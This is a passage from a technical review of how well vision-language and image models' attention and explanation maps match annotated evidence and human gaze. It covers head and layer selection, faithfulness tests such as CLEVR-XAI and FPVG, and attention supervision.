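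Zhang and colleagues used this measure to test whether models find small details. For each of 4,370 questions from TextVQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, they used the box around the text that contains the answer. At each layer, they averaged the attention of all the heads, then divided the relative attention inside the box by the average for all boxes of the same size in the picture. This attention ratio is 1 if the model attends to the box no more than to other places.

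In all four models tested, the ratio was significantly above 1 in most layers, and it was similar whether the model answered correctly or not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models attend to the relevant part of the image even when they answer wrongly.

A small box can have a ratio above 1 and still hold little of the attention, though. With ordinary attention weights, the ratio would be roughly attention correctness divided by the uniform baseline. For a box that fills 0.5 percent of the picture, it could reach about 200, and a ratio of 3 would mean that the box held just 1.5 percent of the attention. Still, by Markov's inequality, a ratio of 3 means that at most a third of the boxes of that size can hold as much relative attention as the answer's box.

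The models still had trouble reading small text. LLaVA-1.5 answered 39 percent of questions correctly when the annotated box filled less than 0.5 percent of the picture, and 51 percent when it filled at least 5 percent. When Zhang and colleagues added an enlarged crop around the box to the original picture, accuracy rose to 70 percent for the smallest boxes and 57 percent for the largest. LLaVA-1.5 divides the picture into a 24×24 grid of patches, so text that fills 0.5 percent of the picture covers the area of fewer than three patches. A model could put all its attention on that text and still lack the detail to read it.

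### Choosing layers

Zhang and colleagues reported results for every layer. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers whose attention best matches the annotated evidence for an answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer attended almost evenly to the whole picture. Layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention and showed no clear spatial pattern. Layers 16 to 26 concentrated on a few places, which often contained the evidence.

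They averaged the heads within each layer and used AUC to measure how well the averaged map separated evidence patches from the others. About 100 annotated examples were enough to rank the layers reliably. They then averaged the maps from the top tenth of layers and tested the result on four sets of questions about documents, receipts, infographics and text in photographs.

| Layers in the average | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
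|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| First half | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Second half | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Chosen tenth | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The choice of layers matters more here than the choice of model. The larger Qwen model scores barely above chance (0.5) when averaged over all its layers, but 0.79 with the chosen layers, close to the two Gemma models.

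These scores don't show how much attention the evidence receives, because AUC ignores sharpness. A few sinks would hardly affect them either.

Sinks would spoil the maps for display, however, so Liu, Chen and colleagues remove isolated bright patches first. If a patch has more than ten times the weight of every neighbor, they replace its weight with the neighbors' average. In the dog example, this would cut the sink from 0.20 to about 0.005 and raise the dog's share to 0.58. The method would fail if the sink were next to the dog, because 0.20 is less than ten times the 0.03 weight of each dog patch. It would also miss two adjacent sinks with similar weights.

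Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the bright patches to textures or edges that resemble the evidence. Kang and colleagues' explanation has more direct support, at least for patches that stay bright whatever the text is about, because they traced those patches to particular numbers inside the model.

### Right place, wrong answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues also compared the attention that each layer gave to evidence patches and to other patches. The deeper layers favored the evidence whether the model's answer was right or wrong. In one example, the model attended to the relevant part of the picture but answered "nano receiver", probably because the phrase often appears near the brand name Logitech in its training data.

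Zhang and colleagues agree with Liu, Chen and colleagues that models often attend to the right place but answer wrongly. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' difficulty in seeing small details, whereas Liu, Chen and colleagues think the models fail to use what they have found, partly because they rely too heavily on text.

To test their explanation, Liu, Chen and colleagues darkened the parts of the picture that received little attention and asked the question again. When Qwen2.5-VL 7B's own attention map guided the darkening, its share of exactly correct answers rose from 73.4 to 78.4 percent. Darkening adds no detail, so low resolution cannot be the only problem. Cropping both enlarges the evidence and isolates it, so some of the improvement that Zhang and colleagues found may come from the isolation. Comparing the model's answers on an enlarged crop and an equally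 large but blurry one would separate the two effects.

LLaVA-NeXT 7B improved the most from darkening, from 38.5 to 49.6 percent, but the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL's attention maps because they had trouble extracting LLaVA-NeXT's. The improvement is therefore not evidence about LLaVA-NeXT's own attention.

### A few heads that locate objects

Averaging the heads in a layer can hide a precise head among vague ones. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looks for individual heads whose attention consistently falls on the object a phrase describes. It uses the attention of the last text token, since that token can draw on the whole phrase. It applies two criteria to 1,000 examples from RefCOCO, a set of photographs with descriptions of particular objects.

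First, a head's total attention to the image must reach a threshold. The researchers sorted the heads by this total and set the threshold where the resulting curve bent most sharply, which was at 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most heads fell below the threshold.

Second, the attention must be compact. They marked every patch with above-average weight, grouped the marked patches that touch, and calculated the entropy of the groups' sizes:

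*H* = −Σ *P*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ

where *P*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of the marked patches. One group gives an entropy of 0, while two equal groups give 0.69. For each example, they listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those that passed the first test. They then counted how often each head made the list and kept the three most frequent.

Neither criterion uses the annotated object, so choosing heads this way doesn't directly inflate their score against the annotations. When Kang and colleagues later compared the heads with the annotations, the heads selected more often also overlapped the annotated object better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

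To predict a box, they blurred the three heads' maps, added them, kept the brightest area and drew a rectangle around it. On RefCOCO's validation set, 86.5 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's boxes were correct by the half-overlap test that Plummer and colleagues used. Shikra-7B, a model trained specifically to output boxes, reached 87.0 percent.

The next table shows what happened with LLaVA-1.5-13B when they dropped one of the criteria or chose new heads for each picture.

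| Criteria | Same heads for every picture (% correct) | New heads for each picture (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the picture only | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| Compactness only | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Both | 87.2 | 67.4 |

Choosing heads by compactness alone works poorly because a compact patch of attention can be anywhere in the picture. A head with all its image attention on one sink would have an entropy of 0, the best possible value. Choosing heads by how often they qualify across many pictures works better than choosing them separately for each picture, since a head that is compact by accident in one picture is unlikely to be compact in hundreds.

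Adding heads helps only up to a point. When Kang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B outline objects instead of drawing boxes around them, it scored 70.3 with one head, 74.2 with three and 65.4 with five. An average over all the heads would include far more heads unrelated to finding the object.

These results don't show that the three heads have high attention correctness. The box depends only on which patches are brightest, and a head can pass the first test with 24 percent of its attention on the picture. If text tokens count toward the total, such a head could score at most 0.24, however precisely it picks out the object.

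### Choosing the head that best matches gaze

Christian and colleagues used human gaze to choose heads, which is more likely to inflate the score. They chose from 784 heads in Molmo 7B-D (28 layers of 28 heads) and 128 in Qwen3.5 9B (8 layers of 16 heads).

Suppose all 784 heads match human gaze equally well, with a true average correlation of 0.20. Each head's measured average will differ slightly from 0.20 by chance. If these errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest measured average will be about 0.23. A researcher who picks that head and reports its score on the same pictures will overstate its match with gaze by about 0.03. With a tenth as many pictures, the errors would be about three times as large, and the best head would score about 0.30.

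Christian and colleagues avoided this with cross-validation. They divided their 200 pictures into five groups of 40, chose the best head using four groups and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had served as the test, then averaged the five scores. A head that scored well by chance on the 160 pictures used to choose it gets no advantage on the other 40.

The choice of head was mostly stable. For people describing a scene, the same Molmo head scored highest all five times. For people reporting someone else's attention, one Molmo head scored highest three times out of five, but the next-best head was within 0.001 of it. Christian and colleagues estimate that choosing and scoring heads on the same pictures would have raised the correlations by at most 0.003. The effect is probably this small because some heads were clearly better than others and because a picture's difficulty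 affects many heads in the same way.

Even with cross-validation, the score describes only the most gaze-like of the model's 784 heads, and the others may attend to different regions. Reporting the median head's score as well would show how unusual the best one is. The procedure held out pictures but kept the same viewers throughout, so the chosen head may match these viewers' gaze slightly better than it would match other people's.

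The models' grids also differ in size. Molmo's maps have 28×28 cells and Qwen3.5's have 8×8, so each Qwen3.5 cell covers 1.6 percent of the picture. If an object fills 1 percent of the picture and lies inside one cell, a map with all its weight on that cell has an attention correctness of only 0.64. Rank correlation with a blurred gaze map depends less on fine detail.

### Heads in models that process only images

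In vision transformers that process only pictures, heads also differ in what they attend to. According to Christian and colleagues, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) found that attention in these models resembles human gaze after self-supervised training, in which a model learns from unlabeled pictures, but not when the same architecture is trained to classify labeled pictures. The training objective can therefore affect which heads are available to choose from.

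Center bias complicates the search for gaze-like heads. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) averaged the attention maps of DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, over a set of pictures. Its heads respond to different kinds of content, but on average they mostly favor the center. Additional training losses produced heads that favor other positions, including some that avoid the center. Choosing heads by their partial correlation with gaze, controlling for the center prior, would avoid selecting heads only because they favor the center.

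A map that resembles human gaze may not be the most useful to a model. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) used maps to choose which parts of a picture a classifier should process. Attention maps from DINO, an earlier version of DINOv2, guided the classifier better overall than maps from UNISAL, a saliency model trained on human fixations. UNISAL's maps tend to have a single smooth peak, while DINO's heads can mark several separate regions. DINO also had the classifier process more of the picture, which may account for part of its advantage.

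### Maps that do not come from attention weights

Researchers can also ignore a model's attention weights and map the parts of a picture that influence its output. Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, compared many such methods on 25 pictures. Their human data combined results from six tasks, including free viewing, searching for an object and rating how recognizable small patches were.

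Maps based on gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if each pixel changed, matched the human maps better than the networks' built-in attention modules did. The best correlation was 0.71. The method of making the map explained 36 percent of the variation in agreement with people, the network's architecture 25 percent, and its training data 1.5 percent. Langlois and colleagues blurred each kind of map by the amount that gave the best match, which could have inflated the scores. But when they chose the blur on half the data and tested it on the other half, the best correlation was 0.73 on the first half and 0.72 on the second.

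The kind of map also matters when comparing results on VQA-HAT, the collection of maps from people who unblurred pictures. In 2016, Das and colleagues scored attention weights, and the best VQA model they tested had a rank correlation of 0.264. In the 2025 retest, *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing and colleagues instead searched for the regions that most affect the answer. They report rank correlations of −0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision.

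The search starts with the original picture and a fully blurred copy. A program adjusts a mask until blurring the marked regions in the original makes the model's answer much less likely, and restoring only those regions in the blurred copy makes it likely again. Penalties keep the marked area small and smooth. The program scores only the answer words that depend on the picture, because a model can often predict words like "was" and "by" from the sentence alone.

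The negative correlations therefore don't show that attention weights have become less human-like since 2016. Neither of Shen's two methods for mapping Qwen2.5-VL's attention gave a negative correlation with the same human maps. Whether attention weights or influence maps better show what a model used is a separate question.

A random map would average a correlation of 0, so a correlation of −0.20 means that the places people sharpened tended to rank lower in the masks than the places they left blurred. Center bias is one possible cause, though Xing and colleagues did not score a center map. The VQA-HAT maps correlate at 0.458 with a center map, so a mask otherwise unrelated to them would score −0.20 if its correlation with the center map were about −0.44.

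The search also works badly when a model can answer without the picture. On the MMVP benchmark, a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's answers lost less than 30 percent of their probability when the whole picture was blurred, leaving little influence for the search to locate. Xing and colleagues removed these questions from their main experiments but don't mention doing so for VQA-HAT.

They also report that the masks and human maps overlapped by only about 1 percent of their combined area. The penalty on mask size makes a low overlap likely, because a small mask would cover little of a large human map even if the mask lay entirely inside it.

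### Asking a model where people look

Researchers can also ask a model to predict human gaze. For *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo recorded where ten students looked in 33 pictures of streets, corridors and parks, each viewed for ten seconds. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as an expert on visual saliency and list 20 to 25 points where people would look, with a weight for each. A program turned the points into a smooth map.

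The predictions had an average Pearson correlation of 0.515 with the students' combined gaze map and an NSS of 0.988. Both scores are higher than those of the center prior that Bylinskii and colleagues tested on other pictures, though the NSS is only slightly higher. GPT-4o's prompt contained an instruction to include a mild center bias, so some of the agreement comes from the prompt.

This score measures how well GPT-4o predicts where people look. The model's own attention while processing the picture could be elsewhere, just as a person looking at the shoes can predict that others will look at the face. The method has the advantage of working with commercial models whose attention weights are not public, and Wang and Vallejo also tried it with Gemini and Claude. But a Pearson correlation of 0.515 from a prompted prediction shouldn't be ranked alongside scores computed from attention weights.

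## Does attention on the right region mean the model used it?

Suppose a model receives a photograph of a green banana and the question "What color is the banana?" It puts 90 percent of its attention on the banana, for an attention correctness of 0.9, but answers "yellow", probably because most bananas in its training data are yellow. If the banana had been yellow, the model would have had the same score and a correct answer, and nobody would have had reason to suspect that it wasn't using the color in the photograph.

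A high attention correctness score shows that the model's attention map matches what people marked, which researchers call plausibility. This is separate from faithfulness, which is how well the map shows what the model's output depended on. Testing faithfulness requires more evidence than the map and the marked region.

A simplified model shows how the two can come apart. Suppose it has a single attention step, and the score for its answer is

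score = Σ αᵢ *s*ᵢ

where αᵢ is the attention weight on position *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the score the answer would get if all the attention were on that position. If *s*ᵢ is zero, the position contributes nothing, however large its weight. If *s*ᵢ is the same everywhere, every attention map gives the same score, because the weights sum to 1. That can happen when earlier layers have already copied the decisive information to every position. The answer then depends on one object in the picture, but not on where the model attends.

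### The 2019 debate about attention in text models

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain the outputs of models that classify texts, answer questions about them or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions, so the vector it computes for each word also reflects the words around it. They reasoned that weights that explain an output should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing those weights should change the output.

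For the other measures, they used the gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input) and leave-one-out (how much the output changes when they delete the word). They compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which, like Spearman's, runs from −1 to 1. On movie reviews, attention correlated at 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the correlation with gradients was about 0.1. When the researchers replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that the correlations were low in large part because the LSTM mixes information between words.

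Like Spearman's, Kendall's correlation can depend heavily on the order of the many unimportant words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but note that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. Noise from unimportant words should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out too.

They then changed the weights and left the rest of the model alone. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the output. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found weights that were almost completely different. In one negative review, the model attended to "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave the same output. The main exception was hospital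 records of patients with diabetes, where shuffling changed the output a lot, probably because a few words identify the disease.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search had too much freedom. The average movie review in the data has 179 words, and the output is a single number. Keeping that number fixed and making the weights sum to 1 imposes only two conditions on 179 weights. The search also chose weights separately for each text, whereas a real model must compute the weights for every text with the same learned parameters. Also, finding a second explanation doesn't prove the first one false.

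They therefore trained a whole adversarial LSTM to imitate the original's outputs while attending as differently as possible. They also tested whether each model's attention weights helped a simpler model that processes each word separately, with no information passing between positions. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. SST is a set of sentences from movie reviews.

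| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, its own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversarial LSTM, its own weights | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
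| Word-by-word model, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Uniform attention lowered the LSTM's performance only a little on SST, and even less on two sets of news articles. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news sets because, they argue, if a model doesn't need its attention, that attention can't explain anything. They also retrained the LSTM from eight random starting points. The attention hardly changed on SST but varied a lot for records of patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those records is weak evidence of anything unusual.

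The word-by-word model did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and usually much worse with the adversary's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about which words matter. This is good evidence that attention picks out informative words, but weaker evidence that the LSTM depended on attending to them. On movie reviews, the adversarial LSTM scored 0.905 with weights that reduced the word-by-word model's score to 0.700. The adversarial LSTM evidently didn't need to attend to the informative words, presumably because it had carried their information to other positions.

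The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that accurate models with quite different attention exist for some tasks, and that this should concern anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". The extent of the problem remains disputed. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary searched too narrowly because it had to repeat the original model's mistakes, which pushes it toward similar attention. But *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention for question answering and sentence inference. Attention may matter more in those tasks because the model has to find the part of the text the question is about.

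Visual question answering resembles those tasks, and UpDn did answer less accurately with random attention maps. But image encoders also mix information between parts of the image, so attention weight on a patch of sky could bring in information about the dog next to it.

### CLEVR-XAI: scenes in which the relevant object is known

Testing whether a map is faithful is easier when researchers know what the model must have used. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) presents such a test, built from computer-generated scenes. Each of the 10,000 pictures shows three to ten spheres, cubes and cylinders of random position, color, size and material on a plain grey surface. A program wrote 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the rendering software supplied an exact mask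 of that object. Another 100,000 questions involve comparing, counting or relating objects.

The model under test, a Relation Network, has no attention weights. Arras and colleagues instead tested explanation methods, which calculate a relevance value for each pixel from a trained network and its answer. They proposed two scores for the resulting maps:

- **Relevance mass accuracy** is the total relevance inside the mask divided by the total relevance in the picture. It has the same form as attention correctness.
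- **Relevance rank accuracy** is the share of the *K* highest-scoring pixels that fall inside a mask of *K* pixels.

As with attention correctness, the baseline for both scores is the mask's share of the picture. In the earlier nine-cell example, the nearly flat map A and the concentrated map B both have a rank accuracy of 1, because the top two cells of each are the two cells of the region. Their mass accuracies are 0.23 and 0.90. Like rank correlation, rank accuracy does not depend on how sharp the map is. It is also unaffected by the order of the cells outside the region, which lowered map B's rank correlation to 0.07.

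The table gives average scores for six methods on simple questions that the model answered correctly. SmoothGrad averages ordinary gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture. Guided Backprop passes only positive signals back through the network. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the answer's score among the units that contributed to it, working backward layer by layer. Grad-CAM uses gradients to combine the maps in the last convolutional layer, then enlarges the result.

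| Method | Mass, all objects asked about | Rank, all objects asked about | Mass, large objects only | Rank, large objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

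LRP does best on both mass and rank accuracy, and the overall order of the methods is similar on the two scores. But SmoothGrad scores higher than Guided Backprop on mass and lower on rank. The scores disagree more for large objects, where the gradient method has a mass accuracy of 0.82 and Grad-CAM 0.29, but both have a rank accuracy of 0.55. Gradient maps can have a few extremely high values, which count heavily toward mass but are only a few pixels in a ranking. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, so many of the highest pixels can lie on the object while most of the relevance lies elsewhere.

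Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers processed the maps. Each pixel has separate relevance values for red, green and blue, and they combined these in whichever way gave each method its best score. For mass accuracy, that meant squaring the values, which sharpens a map much as a lower softmax temperature does. As with map A, sharpening can raise mass accuracy without changing rank accuracy.

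The settings also affect the scores. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 and 0.53 when its path started from an image of average color, but only 0.27 on both when it started from a black one. Arras and colleagues chose the settings using the same masks they used for scoring, so someone applying these methods to a new problem should expect less accurate maps.

### Why the model must rely on the marked object

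Arras and colleagues can score the maps this way only if the model used the object in the question. This is very likely because the background is always the same and the other objects' random attributes reveal nothing about the tiny cyan sphere's material. The model answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly. Guesses between two materials would be wrong about half the time, so lucky guesses can account for only about 2 percent of its answers.

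The masks leave out shadows, which might reveal an object's shape. To see whether this affected the scores, the researchers looked separately at questions about color, whose answers are visible only on the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 for these questions and 0.85 overall, so shadows probably had little effect on it.

The assumption is weaker about how much the other objects mattered. The model has to get the material from the sphere, but a second sphere of a similar color could still lower its confidence. A perfectly faithful map might then give the second sphere some relevance and score below 1. The maps came closer to the masks when the model was very confident, and LRP's mass accuracy rose to 0.90.

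Attention correctness and relevance mass accuracy have the same formula, but researchers use them to judge different things. Liu and colleagues used attention correctness to judge the model, assuming that the map showed where the model looked. Arras and colleagues use relevance mass accuracy to judge the map, assuming that the model used the object. With an ordinary photograph, neither assumption is certain, so a low score could mean that the model used something else or that the map misrepresents what it used.

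A method can also do well on this test and badly on others. In earlier tests, researchers randomized a network's weights or its training labels and checked whether the maps changed. Arras and colleagues note that Guided Backprop failed those tests and Grad-CAM passed them. They suspect the tests are too far removed from the real prediction task. But both results may be correct, because a method could highlight the right objects in this test's simple scenes and still respond too little to changes in the network.

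### Model size and localization

The same uncertainty affects a recent study of whether larger models localize better. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested 11 image classifiers with 7 million to 303 million parameters, including convolutional networks (ResNets and DenseNets) and vision transformers. The models learned to recognize COVID-19 or a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays, or to classify pets in photographs. The researchers mapped each model's evidence with five explanation methods and compared the maps with masks of the infection, collapsed area or animal.

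Of 90 statistical tests comparing models of different sizes within a family, 42 found a significant difference, and the largest model scored highest in only 11 of those 42 (26 percent). Each family had two to four models, so if size made no difference, the largest should score highest in a quarter to a half of the significant tests. The observed 26 percent is near the bottom of that range. Most of the differences were also small.

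Many of the maps score barely above chance. A random map's expected rank accuracy is the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The table shows this fraction beside the lowest and highest averages for any model and method.

| Pictures | Expected from a random map | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.377 |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.293 | 0.458 |
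| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.033 |

Cedro and Chlebus stress that scores for pneumothorax are close to zero. The highest is more than twice a random map's score, but only 2 percent of the way from chance to the maximum score, compared with 23 percent for pets.

Their second score, Dual-Polarity Precision, averages the share of positive relevance inside the mask and the share of negative relevance outside it. The first share is relevance mass accuracy restricted to positive values. Random maps with both signs score 0.5 because their two shares add up to 1, and most of the measured scores were close to 0.5. Grad-CAM has no negative values, so its maximum is 0.5. The researchers give its baseline as 0, but a uniform positive map would score half the mask's share of the picture, or about 0.15 for pets. Grad-CAM's averages on pets ranged from 0.155 to 0.225, so some were hardly better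 than a uniform map's score.

This study provides limited evidence about attention. Its maps come from explanation methods, not attention weights, and only two of its models are transformers. All the images were greyscale, and the tasks had only two classes. The largest model has less than a twentieth as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. The study also doesn't show whether the models used the wrong evidence or the explanation methods mapped the evidence badly. A classifier that recognizes pneumothorax from something outside the collapsed area would score low even with a perfectly faithful map. Liu, Chen and colleagues scored actual attention weights, and larger models didn't consistently score higher there either.

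### FPVG: removing the relevant objects

Researchers can also test dependence directly by changing the model's input. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) ran models on GQA questions three times, with every detected object, with only the objects relevant to the question, and with only the irrelevant ones. Its measure, FPVG, counts a question as grounded if the answer stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. For example, if a model says an apple is red, it should still say "red" when it receives only the apple, and something else when it receives everything but the apple.

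The answer doesn't have to be correct. A model that calls a man a boy may still have based its answer on him.

In the next table, MCAN, OSCAR+ and MMN are transformers, while DFOL and VLR work through explicit steps on a list of recognized objects. OSCAR+ used a different object detector, so its scores are less comparable.

| Model | Correct, all objects (%) | Correct, relevant only (%) | Correct, irrelevant only (%) | Grounded (%) |
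|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 59.2 | 58.1 | 44.3 | 22.6 |
| UpDn | 58.0 | 58.5 | 44.3 | 25.4 |
| MCAN | 65.8 | 67.3 | 44.6 | 26.4 |
| OSCAR+ | 70.0 | 71.8 | 50.2 | 26.4 |
| MMN | 68.2 | 64.4 | 43.9 | 28.2 |
| DFOL | 57.5 | 57.4 | 36.7 | 30.2 |
| VLR | 57.4 | 61.3 | 36.0 | 36.2 |

Without the relevant objects, the models still answered 36 to 50 percent of the questions correctly. Accuracy with all the objects is a poor guide to grounding, since VLR has the lowest accuracy and the highest FPVG. Attention mass may also be a poor guide, since MAC had a higher GQA grounding score than UpDn but has a slightly lower FPVG. The two studies trained their own versions of the models, so this small reversal is only suggestive.

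Most questions fail because the answer doesn't change when the relevant objects are removed. On a smaller version of GQA, UpDn given only the relevant objects kept its answer for about 78 percent of questions, but it passed both tests for only 18 percent. So for about 60 percent, it gave the same answer all three times.

Some of those answers did depend on the picture. Suppose a model is shown a green apple and correctly answers "no" to "Is the apple red?" Without the apple, it may answer "no" again because it finds nothing red. The question then counts as ungrounded, although the first answer depended on the apple. A model that guesses "yes" or "no" at random when the evidence is missing will also repeat its original answer half the time. FPVG therefore understates grounding for yes-or-no questions, and separate scores for open questions would be easier to interpret.

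Incomplete annotations have a similar effect. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the color of a soccer player's jersey. The annotation marks only that player, so his teammates, who wear the same jersey, count as irrelevant objects. The irrelevant boxes can also contain parts of the relevant object, because the researchers excluded a box from the irrelevant set only if it covered more than a quarter of that object.

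In a follow-up, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) applied FPVG to tests meant to prevent models from relying on common answers. One test, GQA-CP-large, changes which answers are common for each type of question between training and testing. UpDn answered 44.6 percent of the questions in this test correctly, and two thirds of those correct answers were ungrounded. The proportion was about the same for LXMERT, a transformer. Reich and Schultz conclude that these tests still reward shortcuts. The true proportion of shortcuts is probably lower because of the problem with yes-or-no questions.

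### Comparing attention with removal

Reich and colleagues also checked whether UpDn's attention favors the relevant objects more when a question is grounded. For a question with *N* relevant objects, they counted how many of them were among the *N* objects with the most attention. This is relevance rank accuracy applied to objects instead of pixels. They did the same for Grad-CAM and for leave-one-out, which ranks objects by how much removing each one changes the answer's score.

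| Ranking method | Grounded questions (% match) | Ungrounded questions (% match) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 60.9 | 26.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 29.8 | 16.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 10.4 | 8.5 |

UpDn's attention does tell us something about whether an answer depends on the relevant objects, since it matches those objects more than twice as well for grounded questions as for ungrounded ones. But even for ungrounded questions, where the answer doesn't pass the removal tests, it matches them 26.6 percent of the time, well above the roughly 5 percent expected from a random ranking. That baseline is roughly 5 percent because the detector found about 91 objects per picture, of which about five were relevant.

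The match measures agreement with annotations, so attention's higher match doesn't make it more faithful to the model than leave-one-out. Leave-one-out can also underrate relevant boxes, because several of the five may surround the same apple, and removing one changes the model's output little if the others still show it.

Reich and colleagues cite Ying, Hase and Bansal, who found in 2022 that attention and leave-one-out were more faithful on UpDn than the other methods they tested, including Grad-CAM. UpDn is a favorable case for attention because it attends to the objects only once before it answers. The result may not carry over to transformers, which have many layers and heads.

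### Unusual inputs

Models rarely train on pictures with most of their objects missing, so an answer might change because the input is strange, even if the model never relied on the missing objects. Arras and colleagues make this objection to tests that alter pixels. They avoid the problem by leaving their pictures unchanged, which works only because the scenes are artificial and the relevant object is known in advance.

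The objection is weaker against the relevant-only test. That test removes more than 80 of the 91 objects on average, yet every model in the table stayed within about 4 points of its original accuracy. The irrelevant-only test keeps about 62 objects, so the number of missing objects can't easily explain why answers change in that test but not in the relevant-only test.

Removing the apple still leaves the model with an unusual input, a question about an apple that isn't in the picture. Replacing the apple with one of a different color would be a cleaner test, because the picture would look ordinary and a model that used the apple should change its answer to match the new color.

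## Training attention toward human gaze

Liu and colleagues' supervised captioning model scored higher on attention correctness than their original one, but they had trained it to attend inside the annotated boxes. When researchers train a model to match human maps, a better match on new pictures shows only that the training worked. To find out whether the model also does its task better, they have to measure task accuracy, and they have to repeat the training with wrong maps to tell whether the human maps caused any improvement.

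### Exceeding the human ceiling

In *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, Qiao, Dong and Xu trained a network to predict the maps in VQA-HAT, which record where people sharpened a blurred picture to answer a question. The network computes three rough attention maps from the picture and the question, and a small recurrent network (a GRU) combines them into one. The training loss is the squared difference between the combined map and the human one. On the validation questions, the predicted maps had an average rank correlation of 0.668 with people's maps, higher than the 0.623 between different people's maps.

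The network can exceed the human ceiling by predicting the average of people who differ. Suppose a picture has four cells, which one person ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks 2, 1, 4, 3. Their rank correlation is 0.6. If the network ranks the cells 1, 2, 4, 3, it agrees with the first person about the top two cells and with the second about the bottom two, so its correlation with each of them is 0.8.

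We can roughly estimate the highest correlation a network could reach with a person's map. Suppose each map combines a pattern that everyone shares with individual variation unrelated to anyone else's. If two people's maps correlate at 0.623, the shared pattern correlates with each of them at √0.623, or 0.79. The network reaches 85 percent of that, so it still misses some of what people's maps have in common.

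The 0.668 may also be slightly too high, because Qiao and colleagues chose how many rough maps to combine using the same questions on which they report the score. Combining one, two, three and four maps gave 0.536, 0.656, 0.668 and 0.553.

They then generated maps for every question in the VQA v2.0 dataset and trained a question-answering model to match them. Accuracy rose from 61.55 to 61.66 percent with one attention map and from 61.84 to 61.99 percent with two. They don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs, and they didn't try training on shuffled maps, so the gain is weak evidence that human-like attention helps. They show examples of better attention maps from this model but give no alignment score.

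The design may explain why the gain was so small. According to their equations, the model answers using its attention weights, but a GRU combines those weights into a separate map, and the loss compares only that map with the human-like one. The GRU could therefore learn to produce a human-like map while the model's own attention changed little. In the first network, replacing the GRU with a plain average of the three maps lowered the rank correlation from 0.668 to 0.411, so the GRU accounted for much of the agreement with people.

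### Training sensitivity instead of attention

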